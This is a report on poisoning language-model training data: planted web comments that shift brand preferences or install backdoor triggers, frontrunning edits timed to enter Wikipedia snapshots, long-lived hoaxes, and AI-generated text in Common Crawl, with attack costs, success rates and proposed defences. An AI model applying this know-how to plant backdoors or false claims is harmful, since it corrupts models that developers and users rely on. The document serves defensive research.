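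These models are tiny by current standards, and the largest is less than a fifth of the size of the smaller *Olmo 3* model. The trend rests on five sizes and one tuning recipe, so the effect may not keep fading as models grow. The test also measured only which of two answers a model assigned a higher probability. It did not measure how often a chatbot would recommend Citroën to someone asking for advice, or repeat a planted factual claim such as that Pfizer's vaccine has milder side effects than Moderna's.

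### How much text an attacker would need

The planted share in these experiments is small, but it amounts to a lot of text in a full-sized corpus. The training mix described in *Olmo 3* contains 5.93 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 59 million. At about 60 tokens per comment, roughly the length of the texts in the experiment, an attacker would need about a million surviving comments, which would take some 25 million attempts even without any spam protection.

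The requirement would be far lower if the number of planted texts matters more than their share. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so at the lowest rate its training data included about 520,000 planted tokens, or fewer than 9,000 comments. It shifted by 11.2 points before tuning. The smallest model received the same share but only a twentieth as much planted text, and it shifted by 3.0 points. This is consistent with the number mattering, but the models also differ in size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the number of planted texts.

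Graf and colleagues also warn that planted comments could more easily dominate a language with little text online. This is plausible, since the scarcity of other text is also why state media supply so much of the Uyghur and Belarusian text in web corpora. Their measurements don't test the claim, because Dolma 3's web text is almost entirely English.

### Treating comments separately

The most direct defence that Graf and colleagues propose is to handle comments separately from the main text, either by removing them during extraction or by filtering them more strictly. Existing extraction tools can already do part of this. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, the extraction function in the pipeline they tested, describes a setting for whether comment sections count as main content. Trafilatura, which FineWeb's developers used, has a similar setting.

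A switch helps only if the program can find the comments. *No comments* (2021) describes a method for removing them from a varied collection of websites, but someone first has to inspect each site's code and record the markers around its comment section. This would be impractical for millions of differently built sites. WordPress accounts for a large share of the open comment forms, which should make the job easier because a few common patterns might cover many of them.

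Comment sections are also hard to identify from the text alone. *Organize the Web* (2025), the source of Dolma 3's topic categories, merged comment sections and discussion forums into one category after finding that language models were unsure which label to give some pages. A developer who removed the whole category would lose a lot of good material. The quality filters for DCLM and Dolma 3 even use posts from a Reddit forum as examples of what to keep.

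Removing individual lines might avoid that loss. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to extract a page's main text and then keep it, delete parts of it, rewrite it or discard the page. Models trained on the cleaned text scored 3.8% to 4.7% higher on benchmarks than those trained with the best competing method, so finer cleaning doesn't have to make a corpus worse. But they did not test it on planted comments, and a model trained to remove noise may miss a false claim that is fluently written.

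AI systems that search the web face a similar trade-off. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that short texts on popular discussion pages could get into the reports such systems write. Excluding all user posts prevented this but made the reports worse.

### Comparing crawls and closing forms

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page and flagging pages with new user-written text. This would catch a campaign that added comments to many old articles at once. But honest readers add comments too, so a developer would need another sign of manipulation, such as the same claim appearing on hundreds of unrelated sites. Pages without an earlier capture also can't be compared, and about a third of Common Crawl's August 2026 release came from new addresses.

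Dolma 3 keeps the latest of several near-identical copies of a page, which works against this defence because that copy tends to include the newest comments. Keeping the earliest copy would avoid this but lose later corrections to the article.

Another proposal is to give less weight to any page with an open comment form, or at least flag it. This is much cruder than removing the comments, because it penalises careful bloggers for letting readers reply, even when no one has planted a false claim.

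Some developers have language models rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this on planted text, rewriting destroyed about 99% of the garbled passages and over 93% of the backdoor triggers, but it preserved 65.3% of the claims that one company was better than another. A good paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning, so rewriting protects much less against misinformation than against backdoors.

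Website owners can reduce the problem by requiring commenters to have an account, limiting how quickly anyone can post, or holding repetitive comments for review. If every WordPress site in the sample had required an account, the share of pages with open forms would have fallen from 3.4% to about 0.7%. Many owners would welcome less spam, though they have little reason to make these changes just to protect other people's language models.

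## AI-generated text in Common Crawl

Language models now write or edit many web pages, most of which, unlike planted comments, are not meant to influence AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 23.6% of the pages with enough text to analyse in Common Crawl's August 2026 release contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. These pages may still be accurate. The 23.6% would include a dentist's accurate description of root canal treatment if a chatbot had polished it, but not a rumour that someone wrote up by hand.

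### Where AI-generated text is most common

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of the archive's page captures.

The share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. It then grew by 4.6 points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards from the final figure gives a share of about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025.

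AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank and divided them into six tiers. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the bottom tier, which holds 90% of all domains, including many sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Differences in language, page length and domain type explain very little of this gap.

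The share also varied by top-level domain, from 29.5% on .com to about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The non-English figure is much less certain, because the detector caught only 36% of the non-English AI text in a benchmark test.

### Why a detector's raw count misleads

An AI detector looks for wording patterns that are more common in language model output than in human writing. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written pages it does not flag.

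To measure specificity, Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector, Open Pangram, on 30 crawls from before 2022, when hardly any web pages were AI-written. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages, a specificity of 95.5%. These flags were almost certainly mistakes, because a stronger commercial detector flagged only two of the 20,100 early pages it was run on, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Open Pangram's sensitivity was about 72.5% on fully AI-generated English text from outside its training data.

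The pages a detector flags are a mixture of AI pages it has caught and human pages it has wrongly accused:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a simple correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the detector flags 20% of a set of English pages, the true share is (0.20 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1), or 0.155 / 0.68, which is 22.8%. Out of 1,000 pages, 228 are AI-written, and the detector flags 165 of them. It also flags 35 of the 772 human-written pages, for a total of 200.

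The raw count is close in this example because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but they don't at other levels. If the detector flags 6% of the pages, the true share is 2.2%, and if it flags 40%, the true share is 52%. An uncorrected series therefore starts too high and ends too low, which makes the growth look slower than it was.

The simple formula uses the same pair of error rates for every page, but Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of early pages that mixed English with another language. Visokay and colleagues therefore grouped pages by language, length, PageRank tier and domain type, and estimated specificity for each group. They added a second detector, Binoculars, for pages with some English, and allowed both detectors' error rates to change once after 2021. They then weighted each group by its number of pages in the crawl. The model gives a 95% probability that the true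 share in August 2026 was between 22.9% and 24.4%.

That range is too narrow because it assumes the model is correct. If the detectors' error rates had stayed the same after 2021, the estimate would be 27.7%, although that version fits the data much worse. In a trial on a smaller sample, the researchers let specificity keep changing from crawl to crawl, which gave a final share between 9% and 22% and an apparent decline in AI text towards the end. The data can't show whether a detector flags more pages because AI text has become more common or because the detector has started making more mistakes on human text. The large rise since 2022 is well established, but the recent acceleration is less certain.

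Text from newer language models may also escape detection. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used the detector Binoculars to find websites whose text is mostly AI-written. Binoculars worked well on sites the researchers made in 2025 with the website builder Wix, but in September 2026 it missed all 67 of their new ones. A commercial detector caught all 67, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

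### Shares of new pages and of all pages

Published estimates of the AI-generated share range from 10% to 50%, largely because the studies counted different things. In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the AI-text detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026.

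That is less than a third of Visokay and colleagues' figure for English-only pages. Part of the difference arises because they left out pages with little text and analysed only each page's main text. They calculate that without those two steps, the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages, which is still above 10%. The Pew researchers also chose their own threshold for flagging a page, and with it the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter threshold may therefore account for some of the rest.

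The share is much higher among new pages than in the crawl as a whole, which also includes pages that have been online for many years. The Pew researchers found signs of AI writing on 35% of the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. If that rate also held for undated pages from the same period, the overall 10% would mean that about 29% of all the pages were published after the release. But only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and they may not be typical.

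*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found a share of about 35% among English pages new to the Internet Archive in mid-2025. The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the marketing firm Graphite published in May 2026. Graphite selected 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial detectors.

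| Study | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters, all languages | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
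| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 49.9% |

Graphite's sample includes only articles, which excludes shop pages and company home pages. Each page must also have a label in its code that identifies it as an article, which sites often add to help search engines. The sample therefore probably over-represents commercial publishers, who have the most reason to produce articles cheaply.

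Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles had stayed near 50% for five quarters, while Visokay and colleagues saw growth in AI text speed up. Both can be true because even if AI writes a constant half of new articles, its share of all pages keeps rising as new pages join old ones. Faster growth would also require people to publish more pages or use AI more on other kinds of page. The measured shares are far below the 90% that Europol, the EU's police agency, forecast for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

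### How accurate the pages are

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people then checked claims against reliable sources. The share of refuted claims did not rise significantly in months with more AI text (correlation −0.19, *p* = 0.27). In a survey for the same study, about three quarters of US adults said they were seeing more false information as AI content spread.

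This is weak evidence that AI pages are as accurate as others, and The Decoder also noted its narrow base. Each checker assessed five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages over 33 monthly samples, or fewer than eight a month. It compared different months and didn't directly compare AI pages with human pages. It also counted only claims that the checkers could refute. If a page invented a detail about an obscure business, a checker would probably find no evidence either way, and the detail wouldn't count as an error.

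Content farms, which publish many cheap articles to earn money from advertising or links, are more worrying. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 nearly identical sites carried no advertisements but linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. Some AI-written sites use the old domains of real organisations. CGS.org, once the home of the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies, later hosted posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

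He and Govindan did not check these sites' facts. An invented author is itself a false claim, and an owner who earns money from visits has little reason to pay for fact-checking. But the count also includes the websites of plumbers and clinics that used AI to describe their services, and those owners would notice at least some of the mistakes.

Machine translation was widespread before chatbots. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) cites research that found a "shocking" amount of it on the web, and He and Govindan note that it makes up much of the web in languages with little online text. A translation repeats any errors in the original and can add its own, for instance by dropping a "not" from a medical warning. A model trained on these languages could pick up many mistakes from translated pages, but none of these studies measured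 how often the translations were wrong. Visokay and colleagues' 23.6% covers only text that language models generated or edited, so it can't be used to estimate the amount of machine translation.

### From the crawl to training sets and search results

AI-written pages can get past at least the simpler filters. Before looking for AI text, He and Govindan discarded pages that failed the quality rules of Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3. They still found 8,526 mostly AI-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, each with at least 15 pages that passed those rules.

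After such rules, the Dolma 3 and DCLM developers apply classifiers that might favour these pages, because their training examples of good text include chatbot answers. None of these studies measured how much AI text remains after that step.

AI systems that search the web may also find such pages. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and 43.8% returned at least one mostly AI-written site in the top ten results. The share is probably lower for searches in general, because how-to questions are an obvious target for content farms. Graphite, however, reports that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT.

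### Training models on the output of other models

If models learn from the web and also write much of it, each generation learns partly from the output of earlier ones. In *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, Martínez and Hernández (2023) reported that an image generator's pictures got worse as more of its training data came from AI, a result they called preliminary.

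In the best-known study, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated this for several generations. The later models became worse at predicting real text, and rare material tended to disappear first. The researchers called this model collapse.

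Rare material disappears because any sample misses some of it. Suppose a fact appears in a share *p* of documents, and a model generates *n* documents that each have the same probability *p* of mentioning it. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fact in one of every 1,000 documents and an output of 1,000 documents, that is 37%. A model trained only on output that lacks the fact cannot learn it, so rarely mentioned facts, such as those about a local bridge, would disappear long before facts about London.

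The main objection is that developers do not throw away the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, their models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) analyzes linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first model's error is *E* and each generation's data replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*. If the new data is added to everything that came before, the error never exceeds (π²/6) × *E*, or about 1.64 × *E*. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in the paper's experiments with small language models.

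Common Crawl is closer to the second case because it keeps its old crawls. Dolma 3 draws on crawls up to December 2024, when only about 11% of newly crawled pages contained AI text. But old crawls can't supply human writing about later events. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein asked what future models will learn from if people stop producing knowledge independently of them.

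Later experiments suggest that the kind of AI text matters as well as the amount. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy in predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Models trained only on AI-written textbook-style material did notably worse on many kinds of text. Developers choose such material deliberately, as the Olmo developers did with their Wikipedia questions, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of the text that content farms add to a crawl.

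Dolezal and colleagues argue that the amount of AI text online has turned model collapse from a theoretical risk into a practical concern. They found that AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were, which fits the idea that rare material gets lost, but they did not train a model on the pages. They also say it is unclear whether collapse happens only when a model learns from the output of its own earlier versions, or also when the text on the web comes from many different models.

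Collapse experiments mostly measure how well a model predicts text or how varied its output is. A model could do well on both and still repeat an earlier model's convincing description of a café that doesn't exist. Keeping old human text in the training data would not correct that error if nobody had written that the café didn't exist.

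## Wikipedia edits timed to enter a snapshot

Old Wikipedia snapshots are a good source of human-written text, but they can preserve false edits that volunteers soon removed from the live site. In frontrunning poisoning, someone times an edit so that it enters a snapshot. Unlike split-view poisoning, this requires control of a page for only a short time. Carlini and colleagues estimated in a 2023 paper how often frontrunning poisoning would succeed.

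The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia because they did not want to harm its community of editors. They worked from public records of past edits and snapshots, so all their results are estimates. Before releasing the paper, they reported the weakness to researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, and the foundation's researchers acknowledged it.

### Predicting the copying time

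In 2022, the Foundation began a snapshot of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each one took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its own share of the articles in a fixed order. A snapshot could therefore include an evening edit to one article and miss a morning edit to another.

The Foundation published each snapshot's starting time, and the copying programs worked at nearly the same speed every time. An article copied nine hours into one snapshot would be copied about nine hours into the next. When Carlini and colleagues used one snapshot to predict the copying times in another, most predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the actual time.

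That best estimate has its own error, because Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copies each article. By checking the edit records for which edits a snapshot included and which came too late, the researchers could determine an article's copying time to within 27 minutes on average. Adding the two errors, they concluded that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the true copying time, on average.

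### How long reverted edits last

To find out how long a bad edit stays up, the researchers examined every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions, which undo an earlier edit, by searching editors' comments for words such as "revert" or "rv". They then measured the time between each reversion and the edit before it.

| Time since the edit | Share of reverted edits still on the page |
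|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | About 35% |
| 1 hour | About 32% |
| 1 day | 10% |

Editors undo half of these edits within five minutes, but many of the rest stay up for hours. Someone who can predict to within an hour when the copy will be made therefore has a fair chance of getting an edit into the snapshot.

The true times are probably longer. The researchers assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which understates the time whenever the bad edit was older. Their method also leaves out false edits that nobody reverted, including those that stay up for months or years. But the table also includes honest mistakes and disputed changes that editors reverted, so they may spot crude vandalism much faster than these figures suggest.

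### Too early or too late

Suppose the program copies the article about the bridge at 14:00, and an editor undoes any false edit after 40 minutes. A wrong opening year gets into the snapshot only if someone adds it between 13:20 and 14:00. A person expecting the copy at 14:00 might aim for the middle of that period, 13:40. That edit would come ten minutes too late if the program ran half an hour early, and the editor would have undone it ten minutes before the copy if the program ran half an hour late.

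Carlini and colleagues calculated the chance of success for a single edit to each article:

P(success) = *B* × (1 − *R*)

Here *B* is 1 if the edit comes before the copy and 0 if it comes after, and *R* is the probability that an editor reverts it before the copy. Editing earlier makes *B* more likely to be 1 but also raises *R*. When the edit was timed to best balance the two, the average over all English articles was 6.5%.

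This figure makes more sense as the chance that one edit gets into the snapshot, which is about one in fifteen. The paper describes it as the share of Wikipedia's articles that an attacker could poison, but reaching that share would take a false edit to every article within about a day. The researchers don't expect anyone to achieve this, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals.

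The 6.5% figure is probably too low for a single edit. The researchers knew each copying time only as a range, so they made the assumptions least favourable to an attacker. They counted an edit as too late if it came after the earliest possible copying time, and they gave editors until the latest possible time to revert it. They also allowed only one attempt per article, although an attacker could restore an edit after its removal. However, they chose the best compromise between early and late editing after seeing the results, which favours the attacker. They think an attacker could estimate that compromise well enough from older snapshots.

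A large attack would still be conspicuous. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 altered articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 edits. In the experiments mentioned earlier, 250 documents gave models a backdoor. Changing the bridge's opening year takes only one successful edit, but a single document may have no noticeable effect on a model. Carlini and colleagues did not train a language model on an altered snapshot, so their work on Wikipedia covers only whether false text can get into the source.

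### Why smaller editions were often easier to target

The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions. The success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and it was higher than the English rate in 22 of the 35.

Smaller editions were often more exposed because their snapshots were easier to predict. Their snapshots are shorter, so the program has less time to drift from its usual schedule. These editions also change less between snapshots, which keeps the copying speed steadier. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had rates close to the English edition's.

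A low rate doesn't always mean an edition is safe. Where people edit rarely, the records give only a wide range for when each article was copied, and the cautious method then produces a very low figure. The researchers think this happened with Slovak and Slovenian. They also had to work out which words mark a reversion in each language, and none of them was an active contributor to any edition. The ranking of individual languages is therefore less reliable than the general finding that many editions were at least as exposed as English.

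Models often depend more on Wikipedia in languages that have little other text online. Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedia editions. Small editions also have fewer volunteers to notice a false passage.

### Random order and a waiting period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker cannot predict when a given article will be copied. A false edit would then have to survive the whole period to be sure of being included. The researchers put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. Because that is a little over a tenth of a day, they estimated that copying in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles.

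The 2.5-hour average looks too low, because a tenth of reverted edits in the same data last more than a day, and that tenth alone adds at least 2.4 hours to the average. The protection would therefore be somewhat weaker than 89.5%.

The 10.5% of articles that the defence leaves exposed can't be compared directly with the 6.5% that the attack reaches without it, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and the 10.5% comes from a simple average. A fairer comparison uses the table of reversion times, which shows that about 32% of reverted edits are still up after an hour. On that basis, random order might cut a well-timed edit's chance of success from roughly a third to a little over a tenth.

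The other defence is to copy every article, wait, and then add any corrections trusted editors have made in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. The Foundation would have to ignore everyone else's changes during the wait, because an attacker could otherwise delete good text or undo a correction. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. This seems the better defence because it also removes ordinary vandalism that enters a snapshot by chance.

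An attacker could still choose articles that few people watch, or use several accounts to restore the same edit. A waiting period also works only if somebody recognises the error. An editor will quickly remove an obscenity from the bridge article but may have no reason to question a change from 1931 to 1913.

### Changes to Wikimedia's snapshots

The Foundation has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system. In January 2026, it decided to publish the new system's files alongside the old ones and to stop making mid-month snapshots, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker. An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two, though developers may use each snapshot for longer.

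The old system worked through the articles one after another. The new one uses a central table of page versions, which is updated daily according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. On the 1st of each month, a program exports the table to files. The timing measurements from 2022 therefore no longer apply to these files. But the export date is still public, and a false edit could get into the files if it was in the table when the export began.

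Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* lists simpler code and more reliable exports as the main goals of the new system, which the engineers did not design as a defence against frontrunning. The published plans include no random order and no waiting period for corrections. An early plan, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, allowed the files to be up to two days out of date, but this delay was not meant as time for reviewing edits.

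The old system also remains in use. The Foundation now encourages people to use the new files, but its engineers have no plan to retire "pages-articles", a file with the current text of all articles. The January decision made this file monthly too but did not change how the old system copies the pages, so the weakness that Carlini and colleagues measured may still exist in one of the files developers are most likely to download.

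Separately, Wikipedia's defences against bad edits have improved with a machine learning model that estimates the probability that editors will undo a given edit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide AbuseFilter condition for revertrisk threshold* describes a way for Wikipedia's edit filters to act on that score before an edit appears on the page. The model works in every language edition, according to PEN America's *The Wikimedia Foundation’s Crucial Spot on the Frontlines of the Disinformation War*, so it should help editions with few volunteers. It will probably catch crude vandalism more often than a plausible wrong date.

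### Live feeds

Developers can also buy a live feed of Wikipedia's text. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the Foundation's commercial service, sells a stream of every new revision, as well as whole snapshots and single articles on request. Its partners include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, but it has not published which of them use the stream, or whether they use it to train models or to answer questions. There is no good evidence that developers in general have stopped using snapshots. For example, one multilingual dataset on Hugging Face comes from Wikimedia files dated 28 June 2026.

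A live feed passes on false edits as quickly as corrections. A chatbot that looks up articles through the feed might repeat a false edit for a few minutes, until a correction arrives. To train a model, however, the developer has to freeze the text at some point, and any false edit live at that time stays in the training data. Outsiders don't know when the developer takes this snapshot, which would make frontrunning very hard but wouldn't keep out vandalism that happened to be live.

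Wikimedia Enterprise's Snapshot API offers free snapshots on the 1st of each month and updates as often as daily for paying customers. A snapshot may include a few articles that editors have already deleted, and these disappear from the next release. A developer who downloads only one snapshot could train a model on a hoax article that no longer exists on Wikipedia.

To help customers judge edits, the service gives each revision's estimated probability of reversion and details such as the age of the editor's account, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary*. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that these are not verdicts on whether an edit is good or bad, so customers have to set their own limits, which isn't easy. In the documentation's sample records, a revision of the article on squirrels has a 39% probability of reversion, and a bot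 with 3.6 million edits gets 16% for tidying up a link.

A developer could also apply the waiting period without Wikimedia's help. The full-history files contain every stored version of each article, so a program could pick the latest version that stayed up for at least a day. The text would be slightly older, which hardly matters for training. For articles in the news, the program might have to go back further to find a version that lasted. Based on the 2022 figures, this would remove about 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert.

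## Hoaxes and slanted articles that survive in Wikipedia

Volunteers have taken years to notice some hoaxes, which are articles or claims invented to pass as true. Organised groups have also slanted real articles for long periods. Text that stays up this long enters Wikipedia's snapshots without anyone timing their edits, and waiting a day for corrections would not keep it out.

### How Wikipedia checks its articles

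Brand-new users can't publish an article directly on English Wikipedia. Articles by more experienced users usually go to new-page patrol, volunteers who check new pages against Wikipedia's rules. The Signpost (2018), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, counted 813 of these reviewers. Trusted authors with "autopatrolled" status skip the review.

Wikipedia uses a label in the page's code to tell search engines not to list an article until a reviewer approves it. The label disappears after 90 days even if nobody has reviewed the article, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google*. Wikipedia's software adds the label when it displays the page and doesn't store it in the database, so a developer who downloads a snapshot probably can't tell from the text which articles are still waiting for review.

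Wikipedia's new pages patrol looks first for serious problems such as attacks on people, copyright violations and vandalism. An invented battle described in sober prose doesn't look like any of these. Reviewers also have a backlog, which on 25 March 2026 included 603 science and technology articles, one of them waiting since September 2025, according to Wikipedia's *User:SDZeroBot/NPP sorting/STEM* (2026).

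After the review, an article depends on whoever is watching it to catch errors. Registered users can keep a watchlist that shows every change to the articles they choose, but an obscure article may have no watcher except its author. Programs such as ClueBot NG undo obvious vandalism faster than a person could, but a fluent false sentence with a footnote can easily get past them.

Wikipedia requires that readers be able to check claims against published sources, but many articles cite none. In April 2026, editors were clearing 153 of these articles a day and needed another 370 days to finish, according to The Signpost (2026), which implies a backlog of about 57,000. An article without references looks doubtful, but a reference to a book that doesn't exist is harder to spot because someone has to look for the book.

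An editor who suspects a hoax can add a warning label to the article. Administrators, volunteers who can delete pages, remove blatant hoaxes quickly, while other cases go to a discussion first. None of this starts until somebody becomes suspicious, and deleting an article doesn't remove the copies on other websites.

### How long hoaxes last

The largest study of these failures is *Disinformation on the Web* by Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016). They collected all 21,218 articles on English Wikipedia that had gone through review, received a hoax label at some point and then been deleted by editors as hoaxes. They left out false statements in otherwise true articles, such as an invented opening year for a real bridge, because Wikipedia has no way to label a single false fact.

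| Time since review | Share of the hoaxes that had received a label |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | About 99% |

Later papers quote different rows of this table, which can make them seem to disagree. The times in it are counted from when a reviewer checks the article, not from when the author publishes it. That made little difference at the time, because reviewers checked 95% of new articles within a day, but it would matter for an article that waited six months for review.

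Most hoaxes fail immediately, but those that don't can last a long time. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year or more. Reviewers had looked at 2,692 of the hoaxes without flagging them. About 4% of all the hoaxes, or roughly 850, lasted more than a month after review, so even monthly snapshots would have included each of them at least once.

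Few people read most of these hoaxes. The 1,175 that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, compared with 3.5 for real articles created on the same days. About a dozen hoaxes had at least 100 views a day, and 24 had more than 10,000 views in total.

Kumar and colleagues searched five months of Wikipedia's server logs for pages whose links had brought visitors to the hoaxes. The average hoax had 1.1 such sources, counting all search engines as one and including other Wikipedia articles. Only 7% had five or more. The paper's abstract describes the long-lived hoaxes as "well cited across the Web", which seems to overstate how widely most of them were linked. However, the logs record only links that somebody clicked, so they miss any that only crawlers followed.

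### What gave the hoaxes away

Kumar and colleagues compared 301 successful hoaxes with real articles and with hoaxes that reviewers had caught. The successful hoaxes had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day.

| | Real articles | Successful hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 |
| Plain text, as opposed to links and formatting (average) | 58% | 71% | 92% |
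| Median number of links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Title already appeared in another article | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 60% |

A successful hoax looks much like a normal article, only longer, but its connections to other articles are harder to fake. The articles that a real article links to tend to link to one another, while those that a hoax links to do so less. Other articles had usually mentioned a real subject for over a year before it got its own page. For 24% of successful hoaxes, the earliest mention was less than an hour old, compared with under 5% for real articles. Users who weren't logged in had added 45% of these earliest mentions, compared with 19% for real articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers preparing for the hoax.

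A program that used all these signs could tell successful hoaxes from real articles with 92% accuracy. Half the articles in that test were hoaxes, but hoaxes are rare on Wikipedia. Suppose one article in 1,000 is a hoax, and the program correctly classifies 92% of hoaxes and 92% of real articles. Out of a million articles, it would flag 920 hoaxes and almost 80,000 real articles, so only about one flag in 88 would be correct. The program could still give volunteers a list of articles to check. When the researchers ran it on Wikipedia's full history, it picked out an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. The article had been up for almost seven years.

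The program also did better than people. Kumar and colleagues showed paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk pairs of similar-looking articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax. People chose correctly 66% of the time and the program 86%. The comparison favored the program, because the participants could not search the web or see the author's history or what other articles said. When the program used only appearance, it scored 47%, no better than guessing. People tended to suspect short articles with few links, so a hoaxer can gain their trust by adding length and formatting.

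### Detection from the text alone

In *HOAXPEDIA*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024) tested whether a program could recognise a hoax from its text alone. They gathered 311 hoaxes, including some that had been deleted from Wikipedia and were recovered from the Internet Archive, and matched them with about 30,000 real articles on similar subjects. Sentence length, word length and reading difficulty were nearly identical in the two groups. In one deletion discussion, an editor wrote, "I wouldn't have questioned it had I come across it organically".

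The F1 score combines the share of hoaxes a program finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The best text classifier scored 0.84 when there were two real articles for every hoax, and 0.79 when there were a hundred. When given only the first sentence of each article, it scored about 0.6. These results are surprisingly good for a program that can't look anything up, but the set of hoaxes is small, and Wikipedia itself has far more than a hundred genuine articles per hoax.

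A classifier given only the dates of an article's edits scored slightly better, between 0.80 and 0.88. Hoaxes tended to have a burst of edits at the start and another at the end, which Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke attribute to the initial review and the deletion discussion. The result is therefore much less useful than it looks, because a classifier that relies on the final burst is partly detecting that editors have already found the hoax.

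They also found that the hoaxes had higher perplexity than the real articles, meaning that language models predicted them less well. A perplexity filter might therefore remove a few extra hoaxes from a training set. But the difference may exist only because the models had probably trained on many of the real articles and few of the deleted hoaxes.

### Public attention before a hoax

Hoaxes may appear more often when a subject is already attracting readers. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, tested this with 83 hoaxes from a public list. For each one, they measured traffic to the articles it linked to, using *B* for the median in the week before the hoax appeared and *A* for the median in the week after:

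change = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*)

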